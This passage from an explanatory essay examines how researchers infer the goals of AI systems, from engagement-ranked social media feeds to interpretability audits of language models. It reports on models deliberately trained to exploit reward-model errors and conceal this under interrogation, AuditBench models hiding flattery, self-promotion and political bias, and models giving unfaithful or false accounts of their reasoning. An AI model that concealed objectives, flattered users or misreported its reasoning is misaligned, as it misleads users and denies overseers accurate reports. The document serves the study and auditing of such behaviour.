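| A | 10 | 9 |
| B | 6 | 7 |
| C | 2 | 4 |
| D | 8 | 2 |

If the pool contains only clips A, B and C, a feed directed at viewing time and one directed at satisfaction both rank them in that order. A researcher could not tell which goal a feed had by watching it rank these three clips, however many times.

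The two goals differ only in where they rank clip D, which could be the street accident. Ranking by viewing time gives A, D, B, C, and ranking by satisfaction gives A, B, C, D. Both put the other three clips in the same order, so no amount of data on those three alone would show which goal the machine has.

D's rank is still consistent with many possible goals. The feed might rank by a mixture, such as minutes + w × satisfaction, where w is the weight on satisfaction. D then comes second if w is below 0.4, third if w is between 0.4 and 3, and last if w is above 3. If D comes second, satisfaction therefore has little weight, though it may still have some. A fifth clip with 5.5 minutes and a satisfaction of 10 would narrow the range, because it overtakes B only if w is above about 0.17. No clip in the table can distinguish viewing time from advertising revenue if revenue rises with every minute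 watched. Distinguishing them would require a clip that people watch for a long time but that carries no advertisements.

Items like D are common in practice. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023) describes two recommenders that recommended different kinds of content, one built on what people actually want and the other on what they would ideally want. The results suggest that readers offered a sensational opinion piece are more likely to read it, and enjoy it more, than readers offered even-handed reporting, but afterwards they feel their time was less well spent and are less willing to pay for the service.

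### Goal and competence

In reinforcement learning, engineers write a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and a program learns behaviour that earns a high total. In inverse reinforcement learning, researchers observe behaviour and infer the reward function that would explain it. They use this method to identify which goal a system is pursuing, whereas the MEG score of MacDermott and colleagues measures how strongly the evidence supports a given goal.

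Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who published one of the first papers on the method in 2000, already knew that more than one reward function can fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good. Some of the ambiguity is harmless, such as whether the feed counts minutes or seconds. An observer can resolve the ambiguity between viewing time and satisfaction for clips A, B and C by watching the system in enough different environments, provided that the system always acts optimally.

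Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that proviso. They were concerned with machines that learn what humans value by watching them, and humans make systematic mistakes. Their theorems don't require the agent to be human, so they also apply to a feed. They split an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and contains all the agent's skill and errors. A pair (p, R) is compatible with behaviour π if p(R) = π.

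The observer sees only π. Suppose the feed shows A, D, B, C. Its goal may be viewing time, and its planner may be good at finding clips that achieve it. Or its goal may be satisfaction, which its planner estimates from viewing time because its logs contain many completed views and few ratings. These two feeds rank every pool of clips identically, so adding a clip such as D cannot distinguish them. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this problem is general. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two, even if only one that ignores the reward function and always produces that behaviour.

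They give three readings that fit any behaviour whatever. Applied to the feed, they are:

1. The feed has no goal. Every outcome is worth zero, and the planner produces this ranking whatever the reward function may be.
2. The feed's goal is to do exactly what it does. Each choice it makes earns 1, every other choice earns 0, and the planner always takes the best option.
3. The feed's goal is to avoid doing what it does. Each choice it makes earns −1, every other choice earns 0, and the planner always takes the worst option.

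Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simpler explanations does not rule out these three readings, even though all three sound absurd. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward function. Applying the planner to the reward function reproduces the behaviour, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. Each of the three readings adds only a few instructions to that description, so all three are close to the minimum length. A sensible account of a human being is probably longer, since it must also specify how strongly each bias affects her. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last claim but label it a conjecture.

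The conjecture is less convincing for a feed. X's software multiplies predictions by weights and sorts the results, and a planner that sorts can be written in a few lines of code. A sensible account of the feed may therefore be about as short as the three absurd ones, but equal length is no reason to prefer it. Simplicity is also no reason to prefer a goal over its opposite, because reversing both the goal and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds only two minus signs to the description. For example, "it seeks viewing time and is good at it" becomes "it seeks to minimise viewing time and gets every choice wrong".

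### What narrows the candidates

If two accounts of the software's goal agree on every ranking it will ever produce, a viewer sees the same clips under both and might reasonably not care which is true. The difference matters when somebody tries to fix the feed. Better survey data on satisfaction should improve the ranking if the feed is directed at satisfaction and estimates it badly, but will change nothing if the feed is directed at viewing time.

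The company could therefore add accurate satisfaction ratings to the data the software receives and see whether D drops. If it does, the ranking was sensitive to satisfaction all along. The theorem still holds after any such intervention, because someone can always construct a planner that fits the new behaviour. But fewer goals remain plausible, and the planners needed to reconcile the others with the behaviour become more contrived. The feedback test for telling a goal from a side effect also relies on interventions.

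Ruling out the contrived planners requires assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. People evidently share some of them, since they often agree about each other's aims and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that minimal assumptions about the planner and the reward function will allow an observer to infer the rest from enough data. For a feed, it seems safe to assume that the software is not perversely bad at its task, because the company's tests would reveal a ranking that reliably minimised what the company wanted to increase. It also seems reasonable to look for the goal among quantities that the system can record.

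Stronger assumptions can mislead. Researchers usually assume that an agent makes random mistakes, and fewer of them when more is at stake, as in the β formula behind MEG. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this assumption fails when the mistakes are systematic. If a feed always overestimates how much people will like shocking clips, a researcher who expects only random errors would think its goal is to shock them.

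### Engagement against stated preference

Feeds also infer their users' preferences from behaviour, with the same weakness, because a log of completed views does not show whether someone watched in horror or with enjoyment. Economists call preferences inferred from behaviour "revealed preferences" and preferences that people report when asked "stated preferences".

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared tweets chosen by Twitter's ranking algorithm with the most recent tweets from accounts that users followed. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person. At the same time, the researchers used Twitter's data interface for outside software to request the ten most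 recent tweets from accounts that the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order, rated the emotions in each one and answered whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it.

Milli and colleagues report the differences in standard deviations (SD), which measure how much ratings vary. A difference of 0.2 SD is commonly considered small, and 0.5 SD medium.

| Algorithm's tweets compared with the most recent tweets | Difference (SD) |
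|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

The last two rows are the most relevant to the feed's goal. Over all tweets, users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection, so engagement and stated preference agree, as they do for clips A, B and C. The political tweets resemble clip D, since the algorithm selected them but users wanted them less than the political tweets in the chronological list. Twitter's experiments had found that people spend more time on the ranked feed, so the selection did well on engagement but, for political tweets, badly on stated preference.

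The table counts against the view that Twitter's feed is directed at users' stated preferences and satisfies them well. But a feed directed at those preferences could have produced the same table if it had to infer them from clicks. Evidence from outside the feed's behaviour makes that explanation unlikely, since Twitter's ranking in April 2023 was based on predictions of ten types of engagement.

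Milli and colleagues also re-ranked the tweets in a simulation, choosing for each user the ten out of about twenty that she said she most wanted to see. The chosen tweets were less angry and less partisan, but almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Stated satisfaction is therefore a different goal from engagement, but it is not obviously harmless, at least when an engagement algorithm picked half of the available tweets.

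The participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats. They also rated tweets one by one in a survey instead of scrolling through a feed. When Milli and colleagues had GPT-4, a language model, label the tweets instead, the pattern was similar, so the findings about content probably do not come from the participants' biases.

### Nineteen personal values

A person's values are presumably more stable than her opinion of one tweet, which may depend on her mood. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 American users of X about 19 basic values from a scheme by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as tradition, caring and personal security. In September and October 2024, a browser extension collected the participants' "For You" feeds and their "Following"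 feeds, which contain posts from accounts they followed. A language model trained on human judgements labelled the values each post expressed.

Epstein and colleagues then used posts from followed accounts to estimate how each value in a post affected its chances of appearing in "For You". Tradition, conformity to rules and the security of society raised the chances, while caring, dependability and concern for all people lowered them. To compare this with what users care about, they ranked the values by importance to each user and by amplification, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if they are unrelated.

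| Correlation with users' own values | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts from followed accounts | 0.30 | about the same | about the same |
| What the algorithm amplifies | −0.15 | −0.23 | −0.04 |

People follow accounts that broadly share their values, but the algorithm favours the posts from those accounts that fit their values less well. The correlation is weak (−0.15) but precisely estimated. In a second, preregistered study, it was −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans. Users had some sense of this. Democrats perceived the algorithm as less aligned with their own values than Republicans did, but both groups overestimated how well it fitted them.

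Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. The posts that people liked and reposted matched their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. The posts they replied to barely matched the values of Republicans (0.06) and ran slightly against those of Democrats (−0.07). X's code from 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. So when a Democrat argues with a post that offends her, her reply may lead the system to show her more posts like it, and she may reply to those too.

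The explanation fits the data, but the data include few replies. Only 149 participants provided usable engagement data, with 961 actions in total, and replies made up 6.8% of engagement. If that share applies to the same 961 actions, the argument rests on about 65 replies. Epstein and colleagues say that the mechanism still needs a causal test. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a news article from the institute that partly funded the work, makes the more general claim that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, which the figures for likes and reposts contradict.

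Value misalignment is also not inherent to feeds. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) produced substantially different feeds by re-ranking posts according to values that users had chosen.

### Turning the algorithm on and off

Both of these studies compare what a feed shows with what people want. To find out what a feed does to people, researchers have to change it. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes in full the experiment that did this with nearly 5,000 users of X. The researchers could run it without X's cooperation, in the summer of 2023, because any user could choose between the algorithmic feed and a chronological one. Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each participant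 to one of the two and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

This amounts to two experiments. In the first, some people who had been on the chronological feed turned the algorithm on, and the rest served as the comparison. In the second, some people who had been on the algorithmic feed turned the algorithm off.

Turning it on moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the questions (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). The criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable to 25.2% of those who switched, compared with 19.6% of the comparison group. Negative views of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, went from 33.4% to 40.9%. Party allegiance and feelings towards the two parties did not change.

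Turning the algorithm off had no detectable effect on opinions. The index moved by 0.02 SD, and the share who called the investigations unacceptable fell by one percentage point. Both changes could be due to chance. A small sample cannot explain this result, because the group that started on the algorithmic feed was three times as large as the other group.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts that people follow. Participants who turned the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists. By the end, the chronological feeds available to them contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the comparison group's did. People who turn the algorithm off still follow the accounts they found through it, so they continue to see much of what it promoted. This may be why an earlier experiment that turned the algorithm off on Facebook and Instagram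 found no effect on political attitudes.

Since people had chosen their original feed, another difference between the groups could explain the asymmetry. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were somewhat older and more often white and college-educated. The asymmetry remained after adjusting for such characteristics, but unmeasured traits, such as how much participants liked to be in control, could still explain it. Most participants also self-reported whether they had stayed on the assigned feed. The shift appears to come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats' views largely unaffected, although the sample was too small to test this reliably.

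Milli et al. and Epstein et al. both use the list of accounts people follow as their baseline. If the algorithm shapes whom people follow, that list reflects the algorithm as well as people's own choices, so both studies may understate what the algorithm has done over the years.

### Why opinions moved to the right

The experiment established an effect on X's users in 2023, but the effect is not enough to establish an aim, because it has at least three possible explanations. Somebody at the company may have wanted conservative posts to spread and changed the ranking accordingly. Conservative posts may have spread as a by-product of ranking for engagement, because they attracted more of the actions that the formula rewards. Or the available posts may have leaned to the right, so that almost any algorithm that added posts from accounts a user didn't follow would have shown more conservative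 material.

Elon Musk's preferences may have added to the effect, but they are not needed to explain its direction. An earlier study cited by Gauthier and colleagues found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content well before he bought the company. It is still easy to suspect that the effect was intended, because Musk had bought the company more than six months before the experiment and endorsed Trump a year after it. Gauthier and colleagues also found that posts from news organisations appeared 58% less often in the algorithmic feed, which could also be deliberate.

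The feed's conservative tilt may be a by-product of ranking for engagement. The average post in the algorithmic feed had 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological one. The algorithmic feed also promoted entertainment, which a purely political aim would not explain. Liberal posts were 3% more likely to appear in it than in the chronological feed, and conservative posts 20% more likely. Ranking for engagement would produce this gap if conservative posts provoked more reactions, and the study of values suggests that angry replies were part of the reason. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, gave a similar explanation, without data, in a post quoted in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). He wrote that predicting replies contributed most to "ragebait", posts designed to anger people, and that the company knew it. He also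 claimed that giving much more weight to replies to friends' posts had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude.

Supply is harder to assess because no outsider sees the whole pool of posts. Among the political posts that Democrats saw, the conservative share was 5.4% in the chronological feed and 9.3% in the algorithmic one. Adding posts by strangers could have raised the share without any political preference in the ranking. But the share also rose for Republicans and independents, from 52.4% to 54.2%. If adding strangers' posts caused both increases by itself, and everyone's extra posts came from one pool, more than 54% of the political posts in that pool must have been conservative. This is possible, since Epstein and colleagues report that posts expressing Republican values received most of the engagement across the platform in their 2024 data. The calculation is only a rough guide, though,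 because the software searches for different posts for each user.

The supply of posts cannot fully explain these results either. Epstein and colleagues looked only at posts from accounts that a user already followed, and the algorithm still favoured tradition and conformity over caring. Epstein told 404 Media that the difference between the parties might come from a larger amount of right-wing content or from Democrats' readiness to engage with posts they dislike, but declined to say which.

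Three tests would separate the explanations:

| Explanation | Rank a pool with equal numbers of liberal and conservative posts | Compare posts with equal predicted engagement | Reduce the weight on replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended boost | Conservative posts still gain | The conservative post ranks higher | Little change |
| By-product of engagement | Conservative posts still gain | No difference | The gain shrinks |
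| Supply of posts | The gain disappears | No difference | Little change |

The last test assumes that replies, rather than some other action, cause the effect. All three tests need the company's cooperation or legal access to its data, because they depend on the pool, the predictions or the weights. The next best option for outsiders is to repeat the 2023 experiment. If Bier is right about the change and angry replies caused the political shift, people who turn the algorithm on now should shift less than people did then.

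All three tests would miss a case in which managers wanted conservative posts to spread, noticed that a high weight on replies had this effect, and kept the weight for that reason. The ranking would behave exactly as it would if the effect were an accident. Telling the two apart requires internal messages, minutes or witnesses, because only the company's aim would differ.

On present evidence, a side effect of optimising for engagement, combined with a favourable supply of posts, explains most of what researchers have observed. A deliberate boost remains possible but has little direct support. These explanations can all be partly true. None of the three research groups studied the system that X described in 2026.

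### What audits with test accounts can add

Real users bring their own histories and wishes to a feed, which makes it hard to tell how much of what they see the algorithm causes. Milli and colleagues recount studies which found that viewers of extremist YouTube channels often arrived through subscriptions and links from other sites, so their own demand may explain much of the viewing. For years before these studies, many people had believed that YouTube's recommendations led viewers to such channels step by step.

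An auditor can remove this uncertainty by creating accounts that follow a script. Suppose three new accounts receive the same first clips. One skips every accident clip, another watches every accident clip to the end, and a third watches them to the end and then taps "not interested". If the second account gets more accident clips than the first, watching caused the difference, since the accounts differed in nothing else. The third account recreates the case of clip D, with high viewing time and an explicit sign of dissatisfaction. If it still gets as many accident clips as the second, the feed evidently gives little weight to the tap. The auditor would need many copies of each account, because feeds also show clips at random to learn how people react.

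Such audits don't need the company's permission, and others can repeat them after the software changes. Gauthier and colleagues cite several studies of YouTube and Google's search engine that found little evidence of filter bubbles, including a 2024 study that used automated accounts on YouTube.

However, a script has no opinions that could shift and no satisfaction to report, so test accounts cannot reproduce what Gauthier and colleagues found about attitudes or what Milli and colleagues found about preferences. Test accounts also lack friends who post and years of history, and a platform that detects them may treat them differently from people. An auditor who uses them sees only the output. If the third account is still shown accidents, the auditor doesn't know whether the formula gives the tap a small weight, the network has failed to learn from it, or the pool that evening contained little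 else.

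## Looking for goals inside the model

Someone with the company's files could find out why a test account that taps "not interested" still receives accident clips. A neural network consists of a long list of fixed numbers called weights, which are different from the weights in a scoring formula. For each clip or sentence it processes, the network computes more numbers, called activations. Interpretability researchers study what these numbers do, and they can read or change any of them.

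To show that a network has learned a goal, a researcher would have to find a pattern of activations that represents an outcome and show that the pattern steers behaviour towards it. A network that predicts whether people will finish a video must carry some information about viewing time, but that information may not steer its behaviour towards longer viewing. A pattern can also steer behaviour without representing any outcome, for instance by making an assistant write longer sentences.

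In the grid with the useless key, suppose a researcher found the pattern in the model that represents the key's position and changed it to represent a different square. If the model then moved to that square from several starting points, going around any walls in the way, that would be convincing evidence that the pattern was part of a goal.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and interventions

A probe is a small classifier that reads a network's activations. To test whether a video recommender's activations contain information about distress, a researcher would run the network on thousands of clips, half of which people had labelled as upsetting, and record the activations. She would train the classifier to tell the two halves apart and then try it on new clips. If it does much better than chance, the activations contain information about distress, though the network may not use it. If the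 probe fails, the information may be absent or in a form that this classifier can't read.

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, so it can turn up things that nobody thought to look for. *Opening the Black Box* (2025) sets out the arithmetic for a recommender. The autoencoder is a second network that learns a large stock of "features", each with its own direction, and rebuilds every activation from a few of them:

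Rebuilt activation = (strength₁ × direction₁) + (strength₂ × direction₂) + … + a constant

The autoencoder keeps only the few largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. Training makes the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original. Suppose an activation is the pair (1.2, 1.6), the constant is zero, and the stock contains feature A with direction (1, 0), feature B with direction (0, 1) and feature C with direction (0.6, 0.8). A and B together could rebuild the pair at strengths 1.2 and 1.6. If the autoencoder can use only one feature, it picks C at strength 2, which gives exactly (1.2, 1.6). A researcher then looks at the clips on which C is strong, and if they are all about football, she labels it "football". The label is her interpretation, so a feature she labels "wants to please the user" may only detect polite phrasing.

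Causal interventions test whether a pattern of activations affects a model's behaviour. In steering, the researcher runs a language model on pairs of contrasting prompts, such as honest and dishonest ones, takes the average difference between the activations, and adds it to the model's activations as it writes. In activation patching, the researcher copies activations from one run into another. If the output changes, the pattern is a cause of the behaviour, which neither a probe nor an autoencoder can establish. It is a cause of a goal only if the change also tracks an outcome, as in the example of the moved key. Interventions can also create what they seem to reveal, because they push a model into states it might never reach by itself.

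### A planted objective and four teams

Researchers can test such tools by planting a goal in a model and asking people who don't know the goal to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave their model the objective of exploiting errors in reward models, which stand in for human raters when a developer trains an assistant. Reward models systematically overrate some kinds of answer. The model gave those kinds of answer whether or not they helped the user, and concealed that it was doing so.

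Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, released a copy of the experiment that anyone can study. "Model organism" is the field's term for a model that researchers deliberately give a fault, by analogy with laboratory mice. *When are concealment features learned*, an analysis of the copy, describes the stages of its training:

1. The model read synthetic documents that described the biases of reward models.
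2. Preference training, which raises the probability of a preferred answer over a rejected one, taught it to exploit those biases.
3. Adversarial training taught it to resist interrogation about what it was doing.

The same analysis starts from 43 autoencoder features that are consistently stronger when the model is concealing something. One feature it examines is absent from the model before this training. Another appears when the model deflects a question with boilerplate about itself, so a feature linked to concealment does not necessarily reveal what the model is concealing.

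Four teams investigated the original model, and three found its objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026, *AuditBench*). *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that teams succeeded by inspecting which autoencoder features were active. Marks and colleagues also introduced a method that doesn't require access to the model's activations, in which the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. A model that has learned to hide something when it answers as an assistant may not hide it when it writes as someone else.

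Four teams are too few to show which tool mattered, and a team that has learned the answer can't play again. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes giving the same game to an AI investigator, which can start afresh each time. The investigator found the objective in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its early guesses, and when the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled the findings, the rate rose to 42%. Its success depended on interpretability tools and a search through the training data. Anthropic developed the investigator on the same game it used as the test, so these rates may overstate how well it would do on other models.

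### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

AuditBench is a much larger test. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to confess to it, which produced 56 models. Several of the behaviours would matter to anyone who gets information from an assistant. They include always flattering the user, steering conversations towards emotional attachment, promoting the model itself in summaries it writes, and subtly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy.

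The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then offered ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| What the investigator had besides chat | Success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Openings that the model must continue as its own answer, written by a helper model | 51.6% |
| User's messages written by the model itself, with a helper model setting up the conversations | 53.2% |
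| Raw text for the model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |

The three best tools do not use the model's activations. Without the helper model, they were no better than chat alone, mainly because the investigator used them seldom or badly. Sparse autoencoders added little overall, with some exceptions. In one set of models that were secretly sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat and 8 of 16 with the autoencoder, whose features pointed to regulation and criticism of government. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder produced a feature for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about code. Honesty steering did harm because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

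Success depended heavily on how the researchers trained the model. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded with 51.3% of the models in the easiest group and 22.2% in the hardest, where no tool improved on chat by more than about two percentage points. Allowing ten guesses is also generous, because an auditor who brought a regulator ten suspicions, at least nine of them false, would not help much.

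### Why a natural goal is harder to confirm

In all these games, somebody knows the answer and can check the guesses against it. When a developer suspects that its assistant has acquired a goal by accident, nobody has a known answer to check against, so a plausible but wrong account may never be detected.

The way researchers plant a goal may also make it easier to find. Szablewski and colleagues gave two small models one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of bringing up submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training until the versions of each quirk appeared about equally often in the models' answers. They then applied four interpretability tools, including activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

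Some similar versions were easier to detect than others, so the tools were measuring more than the quirk. When the researchers mixed the quirk into the model's original training, which is closer to how an unintended goal might arise, it was often among the hardest to find. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in models that had learned it directly, and 16.3% of the time in models that had picked it up from another model's answers. The best results also depended on comparing the model with a copy that lacked the quirk, and many commercial models have no obvious equivalent. The models had about a billion weights each, which is tiny by current standards, so the exact percentages may not apply to larger ones. *How to train your model organism* (2026), which worked with medical models, also found that proxies for a planted behaviour's realism correlate with how easy the model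 is to audit, but it did not establish causation.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tried the tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. They collected odd behaviours from models' answers to real users' prompts and looked for the cause of each one by editing the prompt. For example, Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30, which showed that the original names had caused it.

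The researchers then showed a separate AI predictor the original conversation and asked whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. Some predictors could also use activation oracles, sparse autoencoders, or natural language autoencoders. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the last of these tools, which turns activations into plain English. None of the three tools improved the predictions for either of the two models studied or any of the three predictors. The result is more credible because the research team includes people who built two of the tools.

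Karvonen and colleagues offer a convincing explanation. A planted quirk appears in the activations as something out of place, such as a secret word in a conversation about the weather, so an investigator can look for what doesn't belong. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually already in the prompt, so an investigator would expect to find it in the activations. The investigator needs the link between cause and behaviour, but such a link was explicit in the plain-English descriptions for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

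This is only indirect evidence about goals, because misreading a parameter name is an error, not a goal. The experiment also excluded interventions, because they would have come close to running the edit instead of predicting its result. But the tools did not help with the coding mistake, and a hidden goal is presumably harder to find than the cause of such a mistake.

### A thousand small networks

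Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that better tools would help, because they doubt that models contain goals in a form anyone could read. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks. Both tasks involved separating two clouds of random points, but the clouds' positions and spread differed between tasks. They then used linear and non-linear probes to predict, from a network's raw weights, which task it had learned. Once there were enough networks for a reliable estimate, neither type of probe did better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not directly encode goals, and that for most problems so many different sets of weights achieve the same goal that most pairs of goals become indistinguishable.

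The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that these probes could not read these weights. A network's weights completely determine how it sorts points. If two networks sort differently, the difference must be somewhere in their weights, and feeding both of them a few points would expose it. If they sort alike, there is no difference of goal to find. Raw weights are also unusually hard to read, because shuffling a network's hidden units gives a different list of numbers with identical behaviour. Probes on language models normally read the activations of a single model, where each position in the list keeps its role from one input to the next. It is also doubtful that a network that only sorts points has a goal at all.

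*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024), the paper that Rajcic and Søgaard criticised, did get a positive result from activations. It starts from the idea that a goal-directed system resembles one that pursues a sparse reward, which comes only in a few situations and so requires planning ahead. Xu and Rivera trained versions of Llama 2, an open language model with seven billion weights, on mathematics problems. One version learned from every word-piece of each solution, and another from a single word-piece chosen at random. A classifier learned to tell their activations apart, and it still ranked models correctly after training on a different set of problems. The result is preliminary. The classifier detected a style of training, which would not tell an investigator what goal a model had, and the step from sparse training to goal-directedness is disputable.

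Rajcic and Søgaard's philosophical arguments are stronger than their experiment. Philosophers call a property multiply realisable if very different internal arrangements can produce it. Two mice may both be after cheese although their brains encode it differently, and a single mouse may have several mechanisms that lead it to the cheese. A probe that detects a goal in one model may therefore miss the same goal in the next. The work on quirks supports this argument, since the same quirk at similar strength was easy to detect in some models and nearly undetectable in others. But the argument only limits how far a finding transfers from one model to another. A researcher can still study one model thoroughly and test her interpretation by intervening on the model, though she may have to start again when the company retrains it.

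They also argue that the environment partly determines what a goal is. A mouse may represent only "something yellow" and still be searching for cheese, because cheese is the yellow thing in its world. An astronaut travelling to the Evening Star is travelling to Venus, whether or not she knows they are the same. Similarly, a network that selects a feed might represent only "people like this user finish clips like this one". This serves advertising revenue because of where the company places its advertisements. Interpretability can at best find the goal the network learned, because the company's aim lies outside the model.

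### Recommender models

Nearly all of this research concerns language models. *Understanding Internal Representations of Recommendation Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) says little work had explored how well autoencoders work on recommenders, many of which are not transformers and learn from records in which each user has interacted with only a tiny fraction of the items. *Opening the Black Box* applies an autoencoder to popularity bias, the tendency to recommend what is already popular. *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026) notes that most methods for explaining recommendations explain single predictions without revealing what the hidden attributes mean, and that the attributes learned by matrix factorisation remain largely opaque. This seems to be a small literature, and it studies what recommenders represent rather than what goals they pursue.

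In a feed built like X's, the part that most resembles a goal is the set of weights on replies, shares and reports. These are in a separate formula, so even a complete map of the network would not include them, but anyone with access can read them without special tools. Interpretability could reveal the cues behind the network's predictions. If a researcher suppressed a feature for screams in the opening second of a video, and the predicted chance of a completed view fell for accident clips, that would show that the network relies on screams. The company could then decide whether it wanted a feed that did. But relying on screams to predict viewing isn't the same as seeking them, and as long as the network only predicts, it is hard to see what further evidence would show that the cue is a goal.

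### A model's account of its own reasoning

A user can ask an assistant what it is trying to do, and many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. These accounts provide some evidence of a model's goals. Some of the AuditBench models readily confessed their planted behaviour when asked. After researchers trained them not to, they confessed much less often but kept the behaviour, so a denial is weak evidence that a model has nothing to confess. The false confessions under honesty steering show that an admission can also mislead.

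Karvonen and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, studied models that nobody had trained to conceal anything. They found many behaviours whose cause was hard to predict even from the models' written reasoning. In some cases the reasoning was unfaithful, meaning it did not reflect what had driven the answer. The usual test for this is to plant a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer B, and see whether the answer changes when the hint is removed. If it does, and the reasoning never mentioned the professor, the reasoning left out the cause.

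They also tested whether a model has access to information about itself that an observer lacks. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict how changes to a prompt would alter their own behaviour and, separately, each other's. A model with some inner view of its own workings should predict itself better than the other model can, but neither did. Earlier studies disagree on this point, and larger models may differ. Training did make models considerably better at predicting themselves, but only to about the level of a stronger model that had read the same conversation. When the researchers trained models to explain themselves freely, the explanations sometimes included confident, specific but false details that misled capable readers.

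On this evidence, an assistant's statement of its goal deserves about as much trust as a well-informed outsider's guess, and less if the developer has trained the assistant in how to talk about itself. A feed produces no account of its reasoning, so there is no such statement to assess.

### Who can look inside

The company that built a model has its weights, training data and earlier versions, and can use every method described here. Karvonen and colleagues mention that Anthropic, in its published safety reports on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5, used interpretability tools to investigate questions such as whether the model had recognised a test without saying so. Nobody had another way to check the answers, so Anthropic mostly hedged them. A regulator or an outside auditor can do similar work only if the company hands over the files or a law compels it to.

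Academic researchers can examine the internals of open models such as Llama, and much of the evidence above comes from those models. The results don't fully carry over to other models. Szablewski and colleagues found that changing the underlying model sometimes changed which training methods left a quirk easier to find. Even the AuditBench tools that don't use the model's activations need a technical interface that lets the investigator bypass the normal turns of a conversation, which chat apps don't normally offer.

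Ordinary users can test an assistant the way Karvonen and colleagues tested what caused the oddities, by changing one thing in the prompt and asking again many times. The automated version costs a dollar or two per behaviour. Someone who suspects that an assistant favours a particular insurer can swap the names of the two companies, leave the policy terms as they are, and see whether the recommendation follows the name. This can show that the assistant favours the insurer, but not why. The woman who saw the accident clip can't run even this test, because her feed responds to her whole viewing history, and she can't edit one evening of it and run the feed again.

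## Why an unknown goal matters for public trust

The woman who saw the accident clip can't run the tests that might reveal her feed's goal, but she still has to decide tomorrow whether to open the app. She may feel she shouldn't trust something whose goal she can't discover. Whether she is right depends on what trust is and on whom or what she would be trusting.

### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

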